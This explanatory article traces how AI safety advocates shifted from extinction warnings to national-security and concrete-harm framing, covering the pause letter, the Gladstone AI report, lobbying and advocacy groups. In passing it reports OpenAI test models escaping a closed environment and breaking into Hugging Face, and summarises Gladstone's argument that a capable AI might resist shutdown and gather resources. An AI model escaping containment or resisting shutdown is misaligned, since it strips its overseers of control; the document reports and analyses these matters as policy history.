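# How AI safety advocates recast AI risk as national security, competition with China and concrete harms

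## What did AI safety advocates say in 2023, and why did some change their language?

AI safety is a field of research and campaigning that aims to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than today's. Its advocates include university scientists, nonprofit groups, a few very rich donors and some of the people who run the AI companies. In 2023 their best-known argument was that advanced AI might wipe out humanity. Over the next year, many of them began to talk instead about terrorists with engineered viruses, cyberattacks, rivalry with China and forged videos of politicians. Most still asked governments to oversee the same few companies, but they gave different reasons, and the reasons for a law tend to affect what it contains.

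### The vocabulary of the debate

Framing means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, which affects what the problem and its remedy seem to be. For example, advocates could present an AI model that can help a biologist design a virus as a step towards machines that nobody can control, as useful to terrorists, or as a secret that China might steal. The first group will probably ask for a halt to development, the second for tests before release, and the third for guards and export controls. In this debate, extinction framing presents AI mainly as something that could end humanity. Security framing presents it mainly as a threat to a nation's security, from enemies, terrorists or theft. Concrete-harm framing stresses harms that people can already see, such as fraud, lost jobs or deepfakes (realistic forged images, audio or video).

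A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was one when it came out in March 2023 but stopped being one long ago, so the models that a law about frontier models is meant to cover keep changing.

Nearly every argument about such models concerns misuse or loss of control, and the British government described both in *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the conference it held that November. Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as when a terrorist group gets a model's help with a biological attack. Loss of control is an AI system acting against its makers' intentions in a way they cannot stop. Nobody has seen this at full scale, but there have been smaller, related incidents. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped from a closed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers,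 according to *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), a news report from the office of California congressman Ted Lieu about his bill. Police and intelligence services know how to deal with misuse because there is a culprit, but loss of control has none, and this difference strongly affects which officials will listen.

Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its learned parameters, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can run and modify it. Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, is an example. Supporters value open weights because they let outsiders study models and small firms build on them. But the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023) says that nobody can withdraw an open model once it is released, even if it turns out to have dangerous abilities.

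### The extinction framing at its height

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories, eventually more than 31,000, called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They asked both whether machines should flood the world with propaganda and automate away fulfilling jobs, and whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". They also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, audits, watermarks on synthetic content and legal liability for harm. The letter already contained much of the later, more sober agenda, alongside a call for a moratorium that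 few governments were likely to impose.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists signatories including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. No leader of Meta had signed. Because the statement was so short, people who disagreed about how AI might kill everyone, and about what to do, could all sign it. But it offered legislators no specific policy to enact.

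In a YouGov poll of 1,001 US voters in July 2023, 70% agreed with the sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites the poll as a benchmark for its own survey. Agreeing with a sentence in a poll commits a respondent to nothing and is weak evidence of how that person will vote.

The message had money and staff behind it. In the autumn of 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced the spending of Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Through a fellowship programme called Horizon, the foundation was helping to pay for advisers on AI or biosecurity in the offices of the three senators who led on AI legislation under the majority leader, Chuck Schumer. Horizon's director replied that the programme pursues no particular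 policy and does not choose fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. The warnings reached at least some of their audience. After testimony that September from Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND and others, Senator Mitt Romney spoke of "the fright that exists in my soul".

Other researchers were dismayed, among them Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley. She told Politico that the fixation on existential danger would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, which existing systems already cause. She also thought that government licences for advanced AI, which several advocates wanted, would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with ties to Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that rules for frontier models would mostly burden those rich companies and spare start-ups. The effect would depend on a rule's scope,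 since requiring a licence for every model would favour the incumbents, while duties that apply only to frontier models would fall on them first.

The extinction warning reached its high point among officials in Britain that autumn, though the language was already softening. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered on 26 October, Sunak (2023) read the extinction sentence aloud in full. But he had started with chemical and biological weapons, then terrorists, then criminals, and left loss of control until last, calling it the "most unlikely but extreme" case. He told listeners not to lose sleep over it, promised an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and declined to rush into regulation.

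A week later, at Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised risks from "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control" and the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not use the word "extinction". One advocate, commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site popular in the movement), noticed the omission. The advocate gave the wording "maybe B+" and rated the number and importance of the signatory countries more highly. So governments were the first to replace talk of extinction with language they could sign, several months before the mood in Washington changed.

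### What changed in Washington by spring 2024

Advocates had moved early, and at first they faced few opponents. That changed as companies worked out how the proposed rules would affect them. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, counted 158 organisations lobbying the federal government on AI in 2022 and 451 in 2023. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, using figures from the watchdog OpenSecrets, gives 460 for 2023 and 462 for 2024. Most of these organisations therefore began lobbying on AI in 2023, the year of the extinction statement. The total barely changed in 2024, but different organisations became the most vocal.

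Politico reported in May 2024 that IBM, Meta, the chip designer Nvidia, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political network of the billionaire Charles Koch were lobbying against the approach that safety advocates favoured. Andreessen Horowitz's co-founder Ben Horowitz visited lawmakers and the White House early that year and called parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI regulatory capture, meaning rules that end up serving the firms they bind. "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round," Horowitz said, in Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024). In May two partners of the firm wrote in the Wall Street Journal that large companies were using regulation to seize control of new technologies, and its head of government affairs was "meeting with every corner of Capitol Hill", according to Axios' *Startups and VCs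 step up their DC game* (2024). The signatures of three AI chief executives had given the extinction statement much of its weight, and the firm's argument made those signatures a reason for suspicion.

Safety groups were also lobbying by then, on small budgets. Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that the Center for AI Safety and the Center for AI Policy had registered their first lobbyists in late 2023 and had each spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. The Center for AI Policy wanted permits for high-risk systems and a regulator with the power to pause projects in an emergency. Andreessen Horowitz spent $950,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.7 million in 2024, according to Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million in 2023, though Henshall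 adds that nobody knows how much of that went to lobbying on AI.

On 15 May 2024 Schumer's group of senators published its plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. The first risk the senators name in their introduction is to jobs. *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released* (Fechner, Shapanka and Klein, 2024) points out that the senators did not propose, or even contemplate, a comprehensive AI law like the EU's. Andreessen Horowitz was dissatisfied, since it had hoped for a defence of open models. Lawmakers and lobbyists who spoke to ABC News took the absence of legislation as proof that the industry's campaign had worked. That may be right, but Congress fails to legislate on many subjects even without lobbying.

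Advocates had to be specific even with Ted Lieu, a House Democrat with a computer science degree who already worried about AI. In January 2023 he wrote that he was "freaked out by AI" (Ted Lieu's office, 2023), but by May 2024, according to Politico, he wanted to know which harm a proposed law would stop. In an interview covered in MeriTalk's *Rep. Lieu*, he divided the AI worth regulating into kinds that could destroy the world, kinds that could kill you and kinds that could harm society, and set aside the rest, such as smart toasters. He wanted to see how a law would prevent even the worst of these harms. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, he had a specific harm to point to, and he introduced a bill that would require developers to keep the ability to shut their systems down.

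Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who led the House task force on AI, was less receptive. The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence* describes a Republican policy group's dinner at which he said that the dangers did not include "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He worried about disinformation, the use of personal data to manipulate people, and the help that AI gives to "people that do not mean well". The new lobbying had not changed his mind. He had used the same robot image a year earlier in *Digital data guardrails are the first step in regulating AI* (Obernolte, 2023), two weeks before the extinction statement came out. By the time of the dinner, his position gave his view more weight, and he had told advocates fairly plainly which arguments he would listen to.

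### Why some advocates changed their language

Some advocates hardly changed their language, because misuse had been central to their fears from the start. Bova reported in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* that on the day of the extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, sent reporters a list of ways AI might cause disaster that included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics. Alstott's Senate testimony about existential risk also discussed biology at length. When people like these spoke about terrorists in 2024, they were making the same argument as in 2023, with the step between AI and catastrophe spelled out.

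Another motive is the belief that officials act on threats they already have a duty to meet. No agency is responsible for preventing human extinction, but whole departments exist to stop terrorists, spies and hackers. Sunak reasoned this way when he justified government testing of models by saying that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. Obernolte made a milder version of the argument when he called protecting consumers a well-established role of government. In Fox News' *Lawmakers, tech experts sound alarm over artificial intelligence's potential dangers*, he said he preferred that existing agencies regulate AI within their own sectors. An advocate who holds this belief may fear loss of control most and still talk about anthrax, hoping that an office set up to test models for anthrax risks will end up testing for loss of control too.

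Some advocates also changed their language to win allies. In October 2023, seven months after the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth group, in a letter on licensing whose title included the phrase "Both Present Harms and Emerging Threats". It was a reply of sorts to critics such as Raji. Advocates later looked to the right as well, and Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* covers campaigners who found allies among conservatives. Some of the scepticism about AI they met there came from evangelical beliefs about the creation of human beings, and some came from the harm that chatbots do to children, which can worry parents whether or not they have a view on superintelligence. Matthew and Maria Raine, for example, are suing OpenAI over the death of their teenage son.

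Advocates could give the same testimony about engineered pathogens for different reasons. One might be worried about misuse itself, another might want to create a testing body that could later take on other risks, and a third might want to build a coalition. One person can also hold all these motives. Public statements rarely show which motive is at work, but responses to a compromise can. If a bill did a great deal against bioweapons and nothing about loss of control, the advocate worried about misuse could gladly accept it. The one interested in institutions would look for a clause that let the testers widen their work, and the one building a coalition would ask who else supported the bill.

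Not everyone changed their language. The Future of Life Institute returned to the largest claim in September 2025, when it called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until there is scientific consensus that it can be safe. That statement has drawn about 134,000 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

### Wider support, dilution and distortion

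A change of message can have three results, which can overlap. One is wider support, where people who would not have acted on talk of extinction back measures that also reduce that risk. For example, advocates gain if officials who worry about weapons win the power to test frontier models, and their testers also check whether a model evades oversight.

Dilution means that the new message drops the original concern, so the resulting policies do not address it. A law against deepfakes of candidates may be good, but it does nothing to stop a company from training a system that it cannot control.

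Distortion means that the new message leads to policies that make the original concern worse. For example, if advocates persuade a government that AI will decide its rivalry with China, it may conclude that its companies must move faster and that safety tests are a luxury. The advocates would then have helped cause the race they feared.

Distortion can be seen in budgets, repealed rules and speeches about winning. Dilution is harder to establish because it consists of laws that nobody passed, and the fair comparison is with what advocates would have achieved had they kept to the extinction framing. By May 2024, that framing had led to hearings in the US Congress and frightened some senators, but it had not produced a law.

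## What did the Gladstone AI report say, and what happened to it?

In March 2024, two months before Schumer's group published its cautious plan, a four-person consulting firm called Gladstone AI published a far bolder one that the US State Department had paid for. Gladstone wrote it for officials who try to stop the spread of weapons of mass destruction and used their vocabulary, but kept loss of control and human extinction in the argument. The plan is therefore a good early test of whether security framing can bring those concerns into government.

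### Where the report came from

The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris used to run an AI start-up. They told VentureBeat that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, first made them uneasy, and that GPT-3 a year later convinced them that larger training runs would keep producing more capable models. They left the company and spent a year researching AI safety and briefing defence officials in the United States, Canada and Britain.

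According to Time's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, which broke the news of the report, many of the officials the brothers briefed from 2021 onwards agreed that the risks were significant but told them that another team or department was responsible. In late 2021 they found an office that accepted the job, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, whose mandate covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from new technologies.

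Jeremie Harris and Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official who was then Gladstone's chief executive, briefed the bureau. In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract. Harris told VentureBeat that policymakers were easier to talk to before ChatGPT, and that the subject then became polarised between companies lobbying for light regulation and campaigners demanding a complete stop.

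Gladstone AI worked on the report for thirteen months and spoke with more than 200 people in three governments, cloud computing companies, safety organisations and the frontier laboratories. In an interview for GZERO's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris said the team had also held workshops where government experts on weapons of mass destruction looked for faults in the analysis and recommendations. Gladstone delivered the report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March. A disclaimer on the first page says that the views are the authors' own and not those of the State Department or the US government. A department official repeated this to CNN, and the department did not answer Time's question about whether it had added AI to its list. Many headlines called the report "government-commissioned", which was accurate but gave a consultant's advice official authority that the government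 had expressly withheld.

### Two risks and five lines of effort

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) divides the danger into weaponisation, which most other writers call misuse, and loss of control. On weaponisation, it stresses that an enemy might steal a dangerous system from a poorly guarded American laboratory.

According to the Gladstone AI report, loss of control would come with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can outperform humans in every economic and strategically relevant domain. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gathers resources. A very capable system whose goals differ slightly from its makers' might therefore resist being shut down, and might be good enough at resisting to succeed.

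The Gladstone report blames both risks partly on a race between the laboratories. The first company to build AGI can expect most of the profits, so each has a reason to enlarge its models as fast as it can and put off spending on safety.

The evidence for the two risks was uneven. According to Krietzberg's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report*, an article for TheStreet, Gladstone conceded that it had no direct evidence that a future AGI would behave dangerously, and none that it would behave safely. It relied on theory and on experiments with weaker systems. It also asked technical staff at frontier laboratories for the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" in 2024, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. Harris later disclosed on X that only five to ten people had answered. No such incident occurred that year, which is easily consistent with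 forecasts in that range, but so few informal guesses were weak evidence anyway.

The plan has five parts, which the authors call lines of effort:

| Line of effort | Main measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Interim safeguards, over one to three years | An AI Observatory to follow developments, temporary rules for developers, a task force to oversee them, and controls on the supply of advanced chips |
| 2. Preparedness | Training for officials, warning indicators for AI incidents, and contingency plans |
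| 3. Research | Public money for safety research, including ways to keep AGI under control, and technical standards |
| 4. Law, from the fourth year on | A regulatory agency with licensing powers, and civil and criminal liability |
| 5. International safeguards | A treaty, an international agency to check compliance, and joint controls on the supply chain with allies |

The executive branch could carry out the first part without waiting for Congress. In the fourth part, Congress was to give the proposed regime a permanent legal basis.

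### The boldest proposals

The new American regulator would be called the Frontier AI Systems Administration. Developers would need its permission to train or release any model whose training used more than a certain amount of computing power. Training above a second, higher limit would be illegal. The agency could raise this limit as evidence of safety accumulated, or lower it if existing models turned out to be dangerous. The report also urged the government to consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders. Time called the proposals "sweeping and unprecedented".

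Other proposed measures drew less notice but were nearly as drastic. The regulator would have been able to block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though the report acknowledged that this might harm the industry and prove unworkable. It would also have had emergency powers. In *On the Gladstone Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes these as ranging from suspending one licence to imposing a general moratorium, and says companies could sue afterwards if the order proved unjustified.

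Mowshowitz also sets out the report's sample limits, measured in arithmetic operations per training run. Some duties would start at 10^23 operations and stricter ones at 10^24, or when a model scored 70% on MMLU, a general knowledge test. At the stricter level a developer would have to keep the weights secret, because a leak could endanger national security. From 10^25 operations, training would be banned for now as too risky because of loss of control. This ban, the harshest proposal, therefore rested on the older fear of a system that nobody could stop, rather than on the fear of weaponisation behind the secrecy rules.

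Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so those sample limits would have outlawed a model that had been on sale for a year. Time described the sample cap differently, as just above GPT-4's level. Edouard Harris replied to Mowshowitz that the numbers all illustrated a method and that the regulator would choose the real ones. Mowshowitz answered that readers would treat them as proposals anyway. He liked the tiers but would not have banned any training run below 10^27 operations, nearly fifty times GPT-4's level.

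### How the AI breakout timeline works

The method for setting the limits is based on breakout time, a term from nuclear arms control for how long a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. Harris and colleagues define an AI breakout timeline as the time an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the current state of the art. The government first decides how much warning it needs. If it takes a year to prepare hospitals or repair weak software for a new kind of attack, the timeline should be longer than a year. The regulator then works out how much computing power would let someone train such a system sooner, and requires a licence for that much.

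The authors' own example is a timeline of 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4. The sum needs three quantities:

- C, the number of operations that the training takes
- r, the number of useful operations that one chip performs each second
- T, the time allowed, in seconds

The number of chips that would finish the job in exactly that time is N = C ÷ (r × T).

Suppose, for illustration, that the training run takes 2.1 × 10^25 operations and each chip performs 10^14 useful operations per second. In eighteen months, or about 4.7 × 10^7 seconds, one chip would perform about 4.7 × 10^21 operations, so finishing the run in that time would take roughly 4,400 chips. The rule must therefore keep every actor without a licence below 4,400 such chips, including any that it rents from a cloud company. An actor with 8,800 could finish in nine months.

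The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. One reader of Mowshowitz's post took Nvidia's H100 chip, rated at 989 trillion operations per second, and assumed that training would achieve half that speed and keep the chips busy two-thirds of the time. Each chip would then do about 3.3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which lowers the limit to around 1,350 chips. The same reader estimated that Meta had 350,000 H100s, half of which could repeat GPT-4's training in about four days on those assumptions. The report's example uses worst-case assumptions, which is sensible, since a regulator who underestimates the other side's chips will get less warning than it planned for.

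Better training methods reduce C, and the permitted number of chips has to fall with it. If a GPT-4 equivalent came to need a tenth of the operations, the limit in the first example would drop from 4,400 chips to 440, which many more companies and universities could own. The authors foresaw this, and Time quotes them admitting that controlling AI through computing power might one day become impractical. *Small models, big threats* (2026) supports the concern, reporting from data on more than 5,000 models that the model size needed for competitive test scores fell more than tenfold in a year. Model size is not the same as training operations, but the trend weakens any fixed limit on chips over time.

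The definition is also ambiguous. If "the current state of the art" means whatever model leads the field, the reference point rises each year and the limit on chips can rise with it. If it means GPT-4, because a model of that ability is dangerous in itself, the limit must keep falling. A regulator who wanted to preserve a lead over rivals could use the first reading, but one who wanted to keep a particular weapon out of circulation would need the second.

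Anyone who can download or steal an equivalent model can skip the training, so their breakout timeline is a few hours, however few chips they own. This is why the report combined limits on chips with secrecy about weights. Without the ban on publishing them, the licensing scheme would have restrained only people who trained their own models.

### What happened to the word "extinction"

In the report's executive summary, the word "extinction" appears only in a footnote and in the title of a cited article. The main text refers to "catastrophic risks", which the footnote defines as risks of events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". According to the opening sentence, AI is creating categories of risk that are "weapons of mass destruction-like". An official in the nonproliferation bureau could therefore read the whole argument in familiar terms, and endorsing it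 would have meant endorsing a plan to prevent extinction.

Edouard Harris explained some of this caution in a 2025 comment on the forum LessWrong. He recalled strong resistance behind the scenes to printing words such as "extinction" and even "AGI", and said that in 2023 people could push only so far before it became counterproductive. He did not say who had resisted. By 2025, he thought, whole government offices took AGI seriously, and he gave much of the credit to *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024.

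Time and CNN both led with an "extinction-level" threat, a phrase from the body of the report. Egan's CNN article, *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, also listed the cyberattacks, drone swarms and disinformation that the report warned about. Fox Business led with "uncontrollable" systems turning on humans. A study that officials had commissioned on weapons risks thus reached the public as a warning about human extinction.

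William Falcon, who runs the open-source company Lightning AI, mocked the idea that "open source AI will cause an 'extinction level event to humans'", VentureBeat reported. He was responding to a headline rather than to the report's narrower argument that nobody can recall a published model and that users can cheaply strip out its safeguards.

### How people received it

Greg Allen, who directed an AI programme at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Time that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the cap on training. He said American policy was to impose extra reporting and regulatory duties above a threshold, and he did not expect that to change without some outside shock. When CNN asked about the report, a White House spokeswoman praised President Biden's existing executive order and urged Congress to pass bipartisan legislation.

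Allen had some sympathy with the authors' worry about open models but pointed out that American law stops at the border. "Would that just mean that the open source community would move to Europe?" he asked. Edouard Harris acknowledged that the proposal was difficult. He called open source "overall massively positive for the world" and said the authors had spent a long time looking for alternatives to the ban. The fifth line of effort partly answered Allen's objection, since an international agreement could reach developers in Europe, but it would have taken years to negotiate and the authors wanted the ban considered urgently.

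David Bader, who directs the Institute for Data Science at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Krietzberg that the report contained "a lot of hype" but also identified real threats. He liked its five lines of effort, especially protecting the supply chain, but doubted that AGI was near. He also wanted attention given to biased algorithms, deepfakes and disinformation, and was pessimistic that any law could control the technology. His answer suggests that a reader could accept most of the plan without believing in its worst case. The exception is the ban on training, which there is little reason to support without a serious risk of loss of control.

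Mowshowitz already believed in that risk, but he thought the report failed to make the case to an informed sceptic. He wanted systematic survey data from the laboratories instead of a few alarming quotations. He did see a use for the format, because people who had never considered the subject might feel free to take it seriously once it appeared in a government-backed report. He also defended the emphasis on enemies and weapons as a practical necessity. He wrote that nearly all national security officials can imagine only specific and tangible scenarios, and that those scenarios are enough to justify many of the right measures even though most of the danger lies elsewhere.

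### Americans for AI Safety

Beall had left Gladstone by the time the report came out. On the day of publication he launched Americans for AI Safety, which he said was, to his knowledge, the first super PAC on AI safety. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. His co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement. They wanted to make AI safety a key issue in the 2024 elections and to get Congress to pass a law by the end of the year. Beall told VentureBeat that the group had secured its first investments, whose amounts he did not disclose, and would raise millions of dollars.

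The timing was awkward because Jeremie Harris had described Gladstone as "a neutral source of expert technical analysis", and a co-author started a campaign the same morning. Harris replied that the super PAC was entirely independent and that Gladstone had played no part in choosing the date. Congress passed no AI safety law in 2024, although several senators had proposals with similar aims.

### What became of the proposals

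Allen's forecast has held. As of December 2026, no American law forbids training a model above a certain size. Where governments did set computing thresholds, crossing one brings obligations rather than a ban. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives two examples, the EU's AI Act at 10^25 operations and the Biden administration's rule on the export of advanced AI at 10^26. It forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Gladstone's sample cap also began at 10^25, so a regulator enforcing it without revision would have had to forbid all of those models.

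Even the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not bring back the cap. Ted Lieu responded with his bill on shutting systems down. On open weights, the government moved in the opposite direction from the report. The White House's July 2025 plan encourages developers to publish them, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre.

Instead of requiring licences, a June 2026 executive order kept cooperation with companies voluntary but set up a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* explains that security officials decide which models count as "covered", and that the order contains no public definition of the term. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), by August the administration was regularly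 preventing the release of frontier models on criteria it had not specified.

The Gladstone report recommended that the government be able to refuse permission, and in practice the government now does. But the report proposed an agency created by Congress, with published thresholds and safety standards that developers could meet. Without published criteria, a company cannot design a safer model to meet the government's requirements, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials are checking for loss of control at all.

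Other campaigners still promote the original idea. ControlAI, a nonprofit that praised the report in 2024, proposes a three-tier licensing system for models above set computing thresholds.

### What became of the authors

In April 2025 the Harris brothers went further into national security with *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which examined how the United States might run a government-backed project to build superintelligence and keep China from obtaining it. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators who toured data centres with them. They reported that most frontier laboratories had improved their security somewhat since the first report, but thought that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated all of them.

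The second report still covers loss of control, and the brothers allow that superintelligence may be impossible to control. In 2024 they treated competition between laboratories as a cause of the danger and proposed slowing the leaders down, including by banning the training of anything larger than GPT-4. In 2025 the competitor is China, and they write that decisions about control must be "balanced with an imperative for speed". They argue that security has to come first, because a country that cannot protect its models does not really have a lead, but they also say the government might have to break ground on a secure, gigawatt-scale data centre within months.

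Beall instead joined the AI Policy Network, a nonprofit whose lobbying filings list "uncontrolled superintelligence" as a risk to public safety, according to Congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc*. The filings total $130,000, far less than the millions he had hoped to raise for the super PAC. In his 2025 speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall distinguished the race with China for economic and military power from humanity's race towards a machine it may not control, and warned that confusing the two "invites catastrophe". He still wanted a limit on publishing powerful weights, and he asked for spending on safety research to match the Manhattan Project. He also called for a treaty with China, because he thought the second race could only be "survived".

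In April 2026 he went to Shanghai and Beijing to make that case (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). The three travelled as private researchers and talked about loss of control with Chinese academics, officials and industry representatives, a few weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi held a meeting with AI on the agenda.

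## Which groups and senators adopted national security language in 2024?

The Gladstone report kept human extinction in its argument but used the language of weapons control. Most people who tried to pass an AI safety law in 2024 left extinction out. The change was more gradual than it looked. One group had relied on security arguments since its founding, while another seems to have rewritten its mission only around the time Donald Trump returned to the White House.

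### The Center for AI Safety and its lobbying arm

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, published in May 2023, placed extinction "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Two months later the center's leaders set up the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate body with more freedom to lobby. Its stated mission was to promote policies that "reduce societal-scale risks from artificial intelligence", according to Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc*, a summary of the fund's first tax return. The mission reused the statement's phrase "societal-scale risks" but left out the word "extinction".

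The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's website now gives a different mission, which is to support policies that preserve "U.S. leadership in AI" and guard the country against AI-related security threats. *Action Fund Policy Priorities* starts with Taiwan, which makes nearly all the chips that American AI companies use. If China invaded, the fund argues, American computing power would fall decisively behind. It therefore supports federal money for chip factories, easier immigration for skilled workers, faster permits, stricter export controls, a registry of advanced chips, and geofencing, which disables chips in countries where they are not allowed. The document lists cyberattacks on critical infrastructure under malicious use. It does not mention systems that their own makers cannot control, although the introduction still refers to "global-scale risks".

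Some of these measures could serve the older concern too. A government that wanted to limit the training of dangerous models would need to know who owns the chips, so a registry would help. Subsidies for chip factories are much harder to defend on those grounds, since more chips would probably speed up AI development.

The new wording probably dates from late 2024 or early 2025. In July 2024 the Center for AI Safety held a launch reception on Capitol Hill, where Senator Brian Schatz and Representative French Hill spoke. Washington AI Network's *Center for AI Safety hosts DC launch event* (2024) still described the mission as reducing "societal-scale risks". The center used the phrase again that December in *AISN #45* (2024), and the fund repeated it in its 2024 tax return, available on the data site Siviq. The tax return is weak evidence, because organisations often copy the previous year's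 mission statement. The priorities are better evidence, because they call for American leadership of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in November 2024, and use a name for the American institute that the Trump administration dropped in June 2025.

The timing suggests that the election mattered at least as much as any new thinking about the risks. In the December newsletter, the center looked forward to helping the incoming administration "secure the US from AI risks". In 2025 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund advised that administration to "stay ahead in the race to build a world-changing technology", according to its *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration's AI Action Plan RFI*.

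The center's researchers had already been studying weapons risks. In 2024 they published the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that measures a model's hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was a new group, so it had no earlier extinction language to replace. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, a technology entrepreneur, launched it on 6 March 2024, five days before Gladstone published its report. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) listed three areas of work, which were current harms, such as biased algorithms; national security, including export controls and competitiveness; and "emerging risks", meaning threats that "may evolve unpredictably" as AI improves. The last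 category could include loss of control without naming it.

Carson seems to have believed in the security argument for its own sake. In Axios' *New approach to regulating AI* (2024), he said he had realised while Under Secretary of the Army that AI would revolutionise warfare. The founders first proposed a board to oversee AI auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of company accounts, and an AI Suppliers Group of democracies, modelled on the Nuclear Suppliers Group of the Cold War. They also proposed requiring cloud companies to check who was renting their computers, as banks check their customers.

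*Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*, a later self-description by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), includes "maintaining America's lead" among the group's ten principles. ARI's donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so some of the money behind the extinction warnings of 2023 now supports a group that talks about American competitiveness. ARI also adjusts its emphasis to its audience. State legislators hear from workers but have no say over export controls, and when ARI began a campaign in state legislatures in September 2026, it promised to address "frontier AI risks and threats to workers and families", according to Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* (2026).

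### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) was much blunter at first. In *Introducing the Center for AI Policy*, published in August 2023, Larsen (2023) announced that it would work to reduce "existential and catastrophic risks" and aimed to give the US government a "stop button for AI". It wanted the government to monitor hardware, in addition to the permits and emergency powers it was soon lobbying for. CAIP also said it was "being explicit about extinction risk with policy makers".

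In a second recruitment notice, with a deadline of 30 October, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP, 2023) instead referred to helping the government "safeguard AI development". The proposed law still contained hardware monitoring, licences and strict liability, so the policy was much the same. CAIP had softened its language within about two months, before the industry's 2024 lobbying got under way.

The Center for AI Policy then had to attract congressional staff, most of whom had never heard of it. Its January 2024 panel discussed President Biden's executive order. The main lesson in its *January 2024 House Briefing on Navigating AI's Future* (2024) was about dual use, the possibility that a system built to answer innocent questions could also build new weapons and deceive its users. One panellist, Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, wanted to let Chinese AI engineers stay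 in the United States because that "helps us and it cripples them". The February panel covered foreign interference and deepfakes in elections. The center's *Events* page also lists privacy, education and the future of music as topics.

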